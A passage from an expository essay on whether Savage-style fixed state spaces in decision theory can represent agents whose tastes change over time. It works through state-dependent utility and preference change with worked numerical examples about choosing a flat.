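# Can fixed state spaces in decision theory represent agents whose preferences change over time?

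## What does Savage's theory require of a state space?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Much of the subject concerns choice under uncertainty, where what an agent gets depends partly on what it does and partly on facts it does not know. The standard account of such choices comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He proved that if a person's preferences meet seven conditions, we can describe that person as having a degree of belief in every relevant possibility, assigning a number to every possible outcome, and choosing the option with the highest average value, weighted by those degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this is the best-known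 normative theory of choice under uncertainty, especially among economists. It is normative in that Savage offered his conditions mainly as a standard of consistency that people could use to check their decisions, much as they use logic to check their beliefs.

Savage's theory describes an agent at one moment, but people's tastes in food, work and company change, and they can often see the change coming. How much of this the theory can represent depends on how it handles uncertainty, which it does with a set of possibilities called the states of the world.

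### States, consequences and acts

Savage uses "the world" to mean whatever object the person is concerned about. It can be as small as one egg that may be rotten, or as large as the history of the universe. A state is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Exactly one state is the true one, and the person does not know which. The state space is the set of all states, and an event is any set of states. With a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, there are 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains twelve of them.

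A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. Examples include money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of other people and the will of God. Formally, an act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act.

Savage gives the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

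| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, the top right-hand cell of the table, which gives the outcome of breaking a rotten egg into the bowl with the good ones, seems to have no definite entry. Savage's answer is to enlarge the state space to four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. He thought that this remedy works quite generally. It is the obvious one for a defender of the theory to try whenever a model seems to lack something, since whatever the agent is unsure of can apparently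 be included in the states.

Write P(s) for the agent's probability that s is the true state, and u for the utility of a consequence, a number for how much the agent wants it. The value of an act f is then its expected utility:

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all the states s.

Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers someone who must take a bus or walk to an appointment. Heavy and light traffic are equally likely. Taking the bus has a utility of −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, while walking has a utility of −1 either way. The bus therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is higher than walking's −1, so the person should take the bus.

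### The axioms

Savage began with only a ranking of acts and asked what conditions it must meet for us to derive probabilities and utilities from it. Four of his seven axioms matter here.

Savage's axiom P1 requires a person's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if they rank f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, they rank f at least as high as h. Savage defended transitivity partly by introspection. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the kind of discomfort that contradictory beliefs cause, and he had no trouble reversing one of the three preferences. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality, because many philosophers think a rational person may have no view about some pairs of acts. Savage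 considered letting some acts be incomparable but guessed, without exploring the idea, that it would be a blind alley.

P2 is the sure-thing principle. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property whose value depends partly on the coming election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he buys. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that this story involves two acts while the formal axiom involves four, and they offer a horse race instead. One bet pays $100 if horse A wins, and another pays $100 if horse B wins. If both bets are changed so that they also pay $100 if horse C wins, then under P2 a person's preference between them cannot change, because C's winning brings the same money on either bet. An act's outcome in one state therefore contributes to its value independently of its outcomes in the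 other states, which is why the formula can add up an act's value state by state.

P3 requires that if a person prefers one consequence to another, the preference holds under every event that he does not regard as virtually impossible. Savage considered an apparent counterexample in which someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He prefers the suit, but would switch on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replied that owning a bathing suit is not a consequence. The consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and their ranking does not depend on where the picnic is. P3 therefore works partly as a rule for describing consequences, since the description must include anything that would alter their value.

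P4 requires that a person who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another make the same choice whatever the prize. Savage thought it unreasonable, for example, to bet on the brown egg when the prize is a dollar and on the white egg when it is a penny. P3 alone does not rule out such reversals. Suppose that a woman thinks hot and cold weather equally likely, and that her utilities for cocoa, lemonade and water are 6, 5 and 0 in the heat and 6, 1 and 0 in the cold. If she gets lemonade for a right guess and water for a wrong one, she bets on heat. If she gets cocoa for a right guess and lemonade for a wrong one, she bets on cold. She ranks the drinks in the same order in both states, as P3 requires, but her bets do not show a stable opinion about the weather. Together, P3 and P4 let Savage use a utility that does not vary with the state. Critics object that the value of many things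 does depend on the state, as the value of income depends on one's health.

The remaining axioms are needed mostly for the mathematics. Savage derived from all seven a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. If u represents the person's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b.

### Why there are so many acts

To get this result, the ranking has to cover far more than the available options. Every function from states to consequences counts as an act, a condition that the philosopher John Broome named the rectangular field assumption. The omelet problem has two states and six consequences, so there are 36 functions, of which the cook can perform three. Some of the other 33 are bizarre. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point to the constant act that yields a good six-egg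 omelet in both states. In the state where the sixth egg is rotten, the cook would have to make that omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. He must not only imagine this act but also rank it against the acts he can perform.

Savage needs constant acts because he infers probabilities from bets, and a bet requires a prize that can be attached to any event. But P3 requires that the value of a consequence not depend on the state, so if weather affects the value of lemonade, the consequence has to be described as "lemonade in hot weather". The agent must then rank an act that delivers lemonade in hot weather even when it is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an internal tension in the framework, and it seems to be one, since describing consequences more carefully forces the agent to rank more nonsensical acts. Gaifman and Liu partly relieve the tension by proving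 that two constant acts of unequal value are enough if one wants utilities only for acts with finitely many possible consequences. Their agent must still rank every act that follows one option in some states and another option in the rest.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage accepted in principle that a description leaving out literally nothing relevant would be enormous. In the idealised case, he wrote, a person makes a single decision, how to live, in view of every way that things might go. He called the state space for that decision the grand world. Actual decisions use small worlds, which leave out some of the grand world's distinctions. One state of a small world corresponds to many states of a larger one. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" completely describes a world of one egg, but covers 2,048 states of a world of a dozen eggs.

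Small worlds also simplify consequences. What counts as a consequence in a small world is an act with an uncertain result in the grand world. For example, a man named Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars, which the small world represents as three sure things. In the grand world, the convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the cash depends on inflation and on whether his family falls ill.

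Savage worked out exactly how this can go wrong. Suppose the convertible is worth 8 more to Jones than the cash if the holiday comes off and 2 more if it does not, and he thinks the two equally likely. He can bet on the holiday or against it, with the convertible as the prize and the cash as consolation. Betting on the holiday has an expected gain of 0.5 × 8 = 4, and betting against it has an expected gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1. An observer who assumes that the convertible's advantage over the cash is the same either way will conclude that Jones thinks the holiday has a probability of 0.8, when he actually thinks it is 0.5. In general, the probability inferred from the small world is the event's share of the total expected gain. Jones's choices can satisfy every axiom while the observer mistakes a difference in value for a difference in belief, and the same would happen if the car's worth to him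 depended on a change in his liking for open cars. Savage thought the danger remote in practice, but he admitted that he had no usable test for it and called that "ground for caution".

### One ranking, held now

Savage says his theory "makes no formal reference to time". He treated a sequence of choices as a single choice, made now, of a plan that covers every contingency. For example, if a rotten egg would ruin breakfast and raise the question of what to eat instead, then "break it into the bowl" does not fully describe an act. The cook should compare plans such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

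The same goes for decisions that seem to wait for information. Suppose someone will choose between f and g after learning whether an event B obtains. Savage redescribes him as choosing today among four plans: f in either case, g in either case, f if B and g if not, or g if B and f if not. His preference "given B" is whatever today's best plan prescribes for the states in B. It is not a forecast of what he will want once B has come about. For example, a man may prefer, given that he takes up smoking, that nobody sell him cigarettes, even though he knows that as a smoker he would want to buy them.

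Savage conceded that planning a whole life like this would be "utterly ridiculous", but only because the task is beyond human powers. He denied that possible regret was the problem, and by regret he meant regret over events turning out differently than expected. In this passage he did not mention regret that comes from wanting something else.

### Ana's lease, and three ways for a state space to be fixed

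Ana has to sign a lease today on one of two flats, where she will live next year. One is quiet and the other is on a lively street. She likes quiet now, but she knows that by next year she may have come to like company.

| | Ana still likes quiet | Ana has come to like company |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet flat | 10 | 2 |
| Lively flat | 4 | 9 |

The four numbers are utilities, and we stipulate that they lie on one scale, so a lively flat for an Ana who likes company (9) is almost as good as a quiet flat for an Ana who likes quiet (10). Savage's theorem does not supply such a scale, because it derives a utility function from a single ranking and leaves the zero and the unit open. If each column came from its own ranking, we could replace the 2 and the 9 with 20 and 90 and represent the second ranking just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about comparisons between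 two people, and the point applies equally to one person with two sets of tastes.

Calling a state space "fixed" can mean any of three different conditions. Which one is meant partly determines whether Ana's future taste counts as a state of the world, like the weather, or as a change in the person doing the ranking.

Savage's theory covers only one date, so to compare Ana's choices this year with her choices next year, we must apply it twice. We must also assume that both applications use the same list of states, which the theory itself does not require. If the lists differed, a difference between her two rankings might reflect only that.

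"Fixed" can also mean unaffected by what the agent does. Bradley lists this as one of the theory's conditions on any decision problem. The act must not influence which state obtains or change the probability of any state. Ana's choice of lease won't affect next year's weather, but it may affect her taste for company if living on a lively street can produce that taste.

Finally, a state space can be complete in advance, meaning that it includes every relevant possibility when the agent chooses. Bradley makes this full awareness a precondition for applying the theory. Completeness does not follow from the other two conditions. Ana could use the same list this year and next, containing only things she cannot influence, and still leave something out both times. A complete list also does not guarantee that her choice leaves the probabilities unchanged. Completeness depends on what she cares about,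 since a state need only describe what is relevant. If Ana takes up the cello next year, the thickness of the walls will start to matter to her, and a description that was complete when she signed the lease will no longer be complete because it omits wall thickness.

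## When is a new choice a change of taste and when only new information?

Suppose Ana signs for the quiet flat and a year later moves to the lively street. She may have come to like company, or her tastes may be unchanged and she has learned that two old friends live there. An observer sees the same move either way, but the difference matters when she plans ahead. If she expects to know more next year, she has a good reason to trust next year's preference, but it is less clear why she should defer to a taste she does not yet have.

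### Derived and fundamental preferences

Suppose someone offers you one of two lottery tickets. You don't care which you get until you learn that the left one has this week's winning number. Now you want that one. Your new preference is derived, meaning that you hold it because of another preference (for winning over losing) and a belief (that the left ticket wins). In Savage's terms, your probabilities have changed but your utilities have not. Suppose winning has a utility of 100 and losing has a utility of 0. When each ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, each had an expected utility of 0.0001. After the news, the left ticket has an expected utility of 100 and the right one 0.

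A fundamental preference, or taste, rests on no other preference. One way to find a taste is to keep asking a person why she prefers something until she says she just likes it more. She might say this about preferring the smell of old books to an expensive perfume. Reading happily as a child may have caused this preference, but she does not infer it from anything else she wants. The same preference can be fundamental in one person and derived in another. Some people fundamentally want to do good, and obey God because they believe he commands what is good, while others fundamentally want to obey God, and do good because they believe he commands it.

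Bradley doubts that anyone has fundamental preferences, because even a liking for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. This is a good reason not to treat tastes as immune to information. But if every preference rested on another, the reasons would either go on forever, which a finite mind cannot hold, or circle back, which would not justify any of the preferences. It seems more likely that some preferences rest on no others, even if those preferences can change.

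News can also change a taste without giving any reason for the change. Suppose an outgoing woman learns from a letter that someone she loved has died, and afterwards she no longer enjoys parties. The letter caused the change, but she learned nothing from it about parties that would make them a worse way of getting what she already wanted. Her fundamental preference has changed, unlike the lottery player's. So we can't tell which kind of change occurred just from the fact that a person learned something right before her choices changed.

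### Stigler and Becker's case for stable tastes

Many economists have hoped to explain behaviour without appealing to changes of taste. The best-known attempt is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), in which Stigler and Becker proposed that tastes stay the same over time and are the same for everyone. They did not claim to prove this, but asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it helps to explain. They thought that economists who appeal to a change of taste have usually stopped looking for a change in prices or incomes.

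Stigler and Becker assume that a household combines market goods with its own time and skill to produce what they call commodities, and that only commodities have utility. Each commodity has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. For example, listening to good music builds up a skill, so a later hour of listening produces more appreciation than an earlier one. The shadow price of appreciation falls, and the listener consumes more of it without liking it any better than before.

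Heroin works the other way, because using it now reduces the euphoria, which is the commodity here, that a dose will produce later. Suppose that a dose at first produces 10 units of euphoria and after a year only 5. If the user cuts back from 10 units to 8, he needs 1.6 doses instead of one. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his taste for euphoria is the same. If he cuts back to 4 units, he needs only 0.8 of a dose, and his use falls. Use therefore grows only if the demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that people cut back little when the price rises. Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand produces the addiction, contrary to the usual view that addiction makes demand inelastic. They also predicted that taxes and arrests of dealers would reduce the use of harmful addictive goods only slightly.

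Fashion looks like a harder case. A woman who wore padded shoulders in 1985 would not wear them ten years later, although the jacket looks the same. According to Stigler and Becker, she wanted social distinction in both years, and distinction goes to people who are early in adopting what others will come to approve. Distinction is scarce, so when others gain it by taking up a new fashion, she loses some and has to make more effort to keep up. This explains why fashion is strongest in things that people show in public and replace often. There are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, and more in furniture than in houses. The account improves on saying that tastes are fickle, which doesn't explain why fashion affects some goods more than others.

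Stigler and Becker treated advertising as a source of knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a product will do for the buyer. They had less to say about differences between people, and wrote that they would welcome an explanation of why some become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

### Describing the options more finely

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, set out the general strategy for keeping tastes fixed. The theorist describes the options finely enough for the agent to have one lasting ranking of them. The theorist then treats anything the agent seemed to change her mind about as a gamble over these finer options, and her change of mind as a change in the odds. On this account, the woman with the padded jacket always preferred a jacket that brings distinction to one that does not, and she has learned that this one no longer does. Savage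 similarly replied that the picnicker's consequence is a refreshing swim, not a bathing suit.

Heroin does not quite fit this pattern, because a user who foresaw everything learns nothing new, but a dose does less for him than it used to. In Savage's terms, the same act now has different consequences. Likewise, if the lively street itself has changed since last year, Ana's move might reflect neither new information nor a new taste.

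Dietrich and List give several reasons to think the strategy fails as a general account. Someone who learns by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, must already have given some probability to whatever she comes to believe. The strategy therefore cannot cover a change involving a possibility she had never considered. Learning also tends to go in one direction, since it rules possibilities out. If Ana prefers quiet every winter and company every summer, she can hardly be discovering the same facts again each year. A defender could treat a quiet flat in January and a quiet flat in July as different options, but then the list of options grows each time her preference changes.

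Their best example is a man fighting an addiction to alcohol who will not go into a bar. He now prefers not to drink, but he predicts that once he is inside, the wine will tempt him and he will prefer to drink. If his preferences could change only through learning, he would have no reason to stay out, because anything he learned inside would help him choose better by his present standards. He fears that he will want something different even if he learns nothing new.

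Dietrich and List also object that the agent must have beliefs and preferences about every finer option, which they think is psychologically implausible. In Savage's theory, the number of acts grows fast as we add detail. If we split each of the omelet problem's six consequences in two to record one further detail, its 36 acts become 144. If we also split each of its two states in two, there are 12⁴, or 20,736.

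That complaint has less force against Stigler and Becker, who claimed only that it is useful to treat tastes as stable. They reasonably worried that a theorist who is free to assume changes of taste can explain any behaviour. But Bradley replies in *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc. Nobody directly observes a stock of "euphoric capital" either. The account of fashion is more credible because it has consequences one can check, such as the absence of fashions in pistons, and a theorist who assumes a change of taste ought to offer checkable consequences too.

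Another argument for changes in taste is that if preferences are mental states, and mental states depend on the brain, then anything that alters the brain can alter preferences directly. Heroin, brain damage and lack of sleep all alter the brain, and so do healthy processes such as growing up and pregnancy. It would be surprising if none of these ever changed a fundamental preference. But tolerance to heroin is also a change in the brain, and Stigler and Becker can count it as a change in what a dose produces rather than in taste. So the argument makes it likely that tastes sometimes change, but we can't use it to tell which of a heroin user's choices reflect such a change.

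### Preferences that rest on properties

*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) mentions a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He presumably knew before the crash that planes can crash and that charities need money. Dietrich and List suggest that in such cases different properties of the options come to motivate the person.

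In their model, every option has certain properties, and at any time only some of these motivate the agent. The set of properties that do is her motivational state, M. She also has a fixed ranking of sets of properties, which they call her weighing relation. To compare two options, she ignores every property outside M and looks up what is left in the weighing relation:

In state M, the agent ranks x at least as high as y if and only if the set of properties in M that x has ranks at least as high as the set of properties in M that y has.

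Ana's two flats differ in three properties: quiet, company and low rent. The quiet flat has only the first, and the lively flat has the other two. Suppose her weighing relation ranks company and low rent together above quiet, quiet above low rent alone, and low rent alone above having none of the three.

| What motivates Ana | What counts for the quiet flat | What counts for the lively flat | Her preference |
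|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and low rent | Quiet | Low rent | Quiet flat |
| Quiet, company and low rent | Quiet | Company and low rent | Lively flat |
| Low rent only | Nothing | Low rent | Lively flat |

This year she is in the first row. If company begins to matter to her, she moves to the second row and her preference reverses. She already knows that the lively street is sociable, and her weighing relation does not change. She can also move back, which is hard to explain as learning.

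Dietrich and List proved that, given a technical assumption about which motivational states are possible, preferences have this structure exactly when they meet two conditions. First, the agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, her preference between two options must stay the same when a new property starts to motivate her but neither option has it.

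Stigler and Becker might object that a change in motivation, like a change in taste, can be invoked to explain any choice. Dietrich and List answer that the model becomes testable if we add a hypothesis about what can motivate the agent, or about which situations trigger which motives. For example, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, she can sort her options into at most eight levels, since three properties give 2 × 2 × 2 combinations. Without such a hypothesis, the objection seems right.

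The fixed weighing relation also limits the model. Suppose Ana dislikes company so much that she always ranks a set of properties lower when it includes company. She can stop noticing company, but no change in her motives will make it attractive. If she comes to love it, her weighing relation must have changed, and the model does not explain how.

The model may not give up fixed tastes at all. Dietrich and List point out that one can read the weighing relation as a lasting preference over options as the agent perceives them. On this reading, Ana has always preferred a cheap, sociable flat to one that is merely quiet, and has only now come to see the lively flat as cheap and sociable. They leave it to psychology to decide between the two readings, since both give the same preferences in every situation.

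### What choices can show

We cannot tell from a single change in behaviour whether beliefs or tastes have changed. Suppose the lively flat is better for Ana than the quiet one by 8 if her friends stay in town and worse by 4 if they leave, and she gives them a 0.25 chance of staying. The lively flat's expected advantage is 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4 = −1, so she takes the quiet one. If she learns something that raises the chance to 0.5, the advantage becomes 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, and she moves. The advantage also becomes 2 if the chance stays at 0.25 but her friends' company comes to matter more to her, raising the 8 to 20.

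More choices can help us tell the two apart. We could offer Ana a small bet on whether her friends will stay. The betting odds she will accept should change if she has learned something, but not if only her taste has changed. This test works only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not they stay, an assumption that misled the observer of Jones and his convertible. We could also tell her that her information was wrong. A derived preference should then disappear, as your preference for the left-hand ticket would if you learned that someone had misread the number. If Ana still wants the lively flat, new information is a less likely explanation.

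Some economists and philosophers would say that preferences just are patterns in choice behaviour, with nothing behind them. Beck argues against this view in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, and everyday explanations support Beck's position. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List explain a man's trip to a coffee shop by his wish for coffee and his belief that there is none in the office. If he stays at his desk the next day, it makes sense to ask whether he no longer likes coffee or has found some in the office, and we could find out by asking him or looking in the kitchen.

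Even a complete record of choices would not refute the claim that tastes never change, because a theorist can always describe the options more finely. The man who avoids the bar seems to be a clear counterexample if "drinking wine" is a single option. But a theorist can give him one fixed ranking by treating wine seen from the street and wine seen from a bar stool as two different options.

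## Can future tastes be written into the states?

Ana could treat her taste next year like any other fact she is unsure of, and put it into the states. Let one state be "Ana's taste stays" and the other "Ana's taste flips", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If Ana values each flat by the taste she will have when she lives in it, the two leases come out as follows:

Quiet flat: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

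Lively flat: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5

She should sign for the quiet flat. It is better by 6 if her taste stays the same and worse by 7 if it flips, so the lively flat is the better choice only if the probability of a flip exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46.

This calculation assumes that a flip is equally likely whichever lease she signs, and that she should judge next year's flat by next year's taste rather than today's. Baccelli (2015), discussing a similar example in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that even someone who expects to stay the same has to agree with his future self, though such a person gives up nothing by agreeing.

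The calculation seems a sensible way to reach a decision. It is harder to say whether Savage's theorem could supply its probabilities and utilities from Ana's ranking of acts alone. That depends on how we describe what she gets.

### A quiet flat, or a quiet flat while liking quiet

Suppose the consequence is just "a quiet flat". Its utility is then 10 if Ana's taste stays the same and 2 if it flips, and she violates P3, the axiom that a preference between two consequences must hold under every event. She prefers the quiet flat in both states to the lively flat in both states, so under P3 she should also prefer the quiet flat given that her taste flips. But a flexible lease that gives her the quiet flat if her taste stays the same and the lively one if it flips has a value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so she prefers it to the ordinary lease on the quiet flat. The two leases differ only in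 what she gets if her taste flips, so she prefers the lively flat in that case.

Inferring Ana's beliefs from her bets would give an absurd result. In Savage's method, a person thinks one event more probable than another if they would rather stake the better prize on it. Ana ranks the quiet flat higher, so it is the prize and the lively flat is the consolation. If she bets on a flip, she gets the quiet flat when she likes company and the lively flat when she likes quiet, which is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4. If she bets on something impossible, she is sure to get the lively flat, which is worth 5.5. She prefers the second bet, so an observer would have to conclude that she thinks a flip is less likely than an impossible event. Baccelli derives the same result for a man who would become ascetic if his wife died and would then prefer less money to more.

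The obvious remedy is to describe the consequences more fully, as Savage did with the bathing suit. Ana then gets "a quiet flat while liking quiet", worth 10, or "a quiet flat while liking company", worth 2, and likewise for the lively flat. Each of these four consequences has a single utility, so P3 causes no trouble. But two states and four consequences give 16 acts, and in only four of them do the consequences fit the states. One of the other twelve gives Ana "a quiet flat while liking quiet" in the state where she has come to like company. She has to rank this act even though it is contradictory, whereas the cook who had to rank a good omelet made with a rotten egg could at least imagine a miracle.

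All four constant acts are among these twelve. Gaifman and Liu need only two constant acts, but none of Ana's is possible, because no consequence on her list can happen in both states. She could add consequences that can, such as receiving $1,000 or receiving nothing. But then we would have to assume that the money is worth the same to her whichever taste she has, and the fuller descriptions were supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

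The problem arises because a future taste belongs on both sides of Savage's division between consequences and states of the world. *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica 1991) quotes Savage's suggestion that consequences be called "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". Ana's taste next year is a state of the person, but it is also part of the state of the world, because she is uncertain about it and does not choose it. If we put it in both places, some acts will assign a consequence in which Ana has one taste to a state in which she has another.

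Baccelli also objects that if we write the state into every consequence, we can no longer describe a person whose utility for the same thing varies with the state. Such people plainly exist, and Savage presented P3 and P4 as conditions that a person's preferences might fail to meet.

### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this kind of difficulty in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in 1987. In Aumann's example, which later writers have developed, Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. We offer him bets to find out how likely he thinks it is to succeed. But money may mean much less to him if she dies.

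Savage answered that the consequences are things like "$50 and the operation has failed", not sums of money. Mr. Smith must then rank an act that brings him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Bradley reports that Savage compared such acts to "construction lines in geometry". He thought a person could say whether an act would be attractive even if it was not available.

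The comparison is not very convincing, because a geometer can actually draw a construction line and erase it when the proof is finished. Bradley replies with the example of life insurance. The consequence of a policy is something like "the policy pays out and I am dead", which cannot occur in any state where I am alive. Even if I somehow preferred being paid and alive to being paid and dead, it is unclear why rationality should require me to keep that preference given that I am dead. Similarly, Ana may prefer a quiet flat while liking quiet (10) to a lively flat while liking company (9), but it is hard to see what it would mean for her to hold this preference given that she likes company, since the first outcome could not then occur.

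Savage also wrote to Aumann that "a consequence is in the last analysis an experience", which is a more promising reply for changes of taste. If what Ana gets from a flat is a certain amount of enjoyment, she can get that amount with either taste, and the contradictory acts disappear. But Bradley doubts that the value of an experience is independent of the state. He would generally rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend has just died. Ana might similarly think that coming to like company would be a change for the worse, and that an evening enjoyed in company would be worth less than a quiet evening enjoyed just as much. Savage's reply therefore works only if we assume that she cares how much she enjoys her flat and not which taste she is satisfying.

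Savage told Aumann that the consequences he had given were "not ultimate", and Modica quotes him as adding that an ultimate analysis probably does not exist.

### Why choices do not reveal the probabilities

We could instead keep the simple consequences and let their utility vary with the state. Economists who study insurance do this routinely. Ana's calculation still works, but an observer can no longer infer her probabilities from her choices.

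The reason is that each state contributes to the value of an act only through a product, the probability of the state times the utility of what she gets there. Different probabilities and utilities can give the same products:

| | Taste stays | Taste flips |
|---|---|---|
| **First description:** probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Utility of quiet flat | 10 | 2 |
| Utility of lively flat | 4 | 9 |
| **Second description:** probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
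| Utility of quiet flat | 17.5 | 1 |
| Utility of lively flat | 7 | 4.5 |

On the second description, the quiet flat is worth 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.6, the lively flat 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 5.5, and the flexible lease 9.7, the same values as on the first. Ana's choices therefore can't show which description is right, even though she expects to keep her taste on the first and to lose it on the second, where the choice of flat will matter much less to her if she does.

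There are infinitely many such descriptions. Baccelli takes a general recipe for them from the economist Edi Karni. The recipe is to multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here the numbers are 4/7 for the state in which her taste stays and 2 for the state in which it flips.

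It would not help if Ana's preferences met all of Savage's axioms. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but would enjoy every dollar half as much if she died. Baccelli shows that Smith's bets satisfy every axiom, yet Savage's method gives success a probability of 2/3. The theorem yields a unique probability only because Savage uses a utility that does not vary with the state. The axioms guarantee that some such utility fits the person's choices, but not that it is the person's real utility. The observer who misread Jones's wish for a convertible made the same kind of mistake.

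In a more extreme case, Mr. Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that no sum of money would matter to him. Savage's method then gives her death a probability of zero, however likely he thinks it is. Similarly, if Ana might stop caring where she lives, her choice of lease could not show how likely she thinks that is. According to Baccelli, choices can show only that a person gives a positive probability to any event that affects what they choose.

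None of this matters for choosing between the two leases, and some decision theorists are content to find the products without separating probability from utility. Baccelli objects that this gives up on finding out what people believe. If Mr. Smith is himself a surgeon, his wife may want to know what he thinks of her chances before she agrees to the operation.

Ana can use the separate numbers too. Suppose a good study of people like her convinces her that the probability of a flip is 0.5. On the first description, the quiet flat is now worth 6 and the lively flat 6.5, so she should switch to the lively one. On the second, the quiet flat is worth 9.25 and the lively flat 5.75, so she should still take the quiet one. The two descriptions matched on every act before the study, but they lead to different choices once she adopts the new probability.

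### Preferences under probabilities the agent does not hold

One way to tell the descriptions apart is to ask Ana what she would prefer if the probabilities were different. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) use data of this kind in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*. They add the preferences the agent would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states to the agent's actual preferences, and require the two to be consistent. If Ana says she would take the lively flat given a 0.5 chance of a flip, the second description is wrong.

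However, the theorist chooses the hypothetical distribution arbitrarily, so Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, conclude that the method does not guarantee a unique probability. Ana's answers might fit one set of utilities for a 0.5 chance of a flip and another for a 0.2 chance. The probability we attribute to her would then depend on which chance we asked about.

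An earlier system does guarantee uniqueness, but it requires more of the agent. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler 1980) starts with an ordinary ranking of acts. Each state has its own list of available prizes, so the agent never has to rank an impossible act. From this ranking we learn only the product of each state's probability and the prize's utility in that state. For Ana, these products are 7 for the quiet flat and 2.8 for the lively one if her taste stays the same, and 0.6 and 2.7 if it flips.

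The agent also ranks lotteries whose outcomes each combine a prize with a state, such as "a lively flat while liking company". The chances in these lotteries are stated, so the agent's own opinion about which state is likely does not affect the ranking. Let a quiet flat have a utility of 10 while liking quiet and 2 while liking company. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a lively flat while liking company and a lottery with a 7/8 chance of the outcome worth 10 and a 1/8 chance of the outcome worth 2. Then the lively flat while liking company has a utility of 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 2 = 9. If a lively flat while liking quiet is instead matched by a lottery with a 1/4 chance of the outcome worth 10 and a 3/4 chance of the outcome worth 2, its utility is 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 2 = 4.

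Finally, Karni and Schmeidler require the two rankings to agree about the prizes within any single state. We can then find each state's probability by dividing the flats' difference in the products by their difference in utility. If Ana's taste stays the same, the quiet flat leads by 4.2 in the products and 6 in utility, so the probability is 4.2/6 = 0.7. If it flips, the lively flat leads by 2.1 and 7, so the probability is 2.1/7 = 0.3. If we measured the products on a different scale, both ratios would change by the same factor, and dividing each by their sum would still give 0.7 and 0.3. The probabilities are unique as long as there is no state in which the agent is indifferent between all the prizes.

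The difficulty lies in ranking lotteries. Karni and Schmeidler describe a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. He can easily say which he would prefer given a 15 percent chance of rain. But he must also say whether he would rather be in the stadium in the rain or at home while the sun is shining. They admit that it is hard to imagine anyone actually facing this choice, though they think the comparison is conceivable.

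Baccelli points out that Savage's agent must rank impossible options, while this one ranks options that are each possible but that nobody could ever choose between. That seems to be an improvement, since Ana can understand what it would be to live on a lively street and like company, and people do wonder whether they would be happier if they were more sociable. But an observer has to learn her ranking by asking her, and many economists have wanted to rely on choices alone. Karni and Schmeidler report that the economist Kenneth Arrow thought observation could not uniquely separate tastes from beliefs when preferences depend on the state. They replied that whether it could depended on how far one can reasonably restrict behaviour. Baccelli argues that, for an agent who cannot influence the events in question, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

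The comparison is also harder for Ana than for the football fan. He likes football and dislikes getting wet, and he can judge both afternoons by those same tastes. To answer 7/8, Ana has to weigh satisfying one taste against satisfying another, which assumes that the two can be compared.

### What an agent tries to bring about

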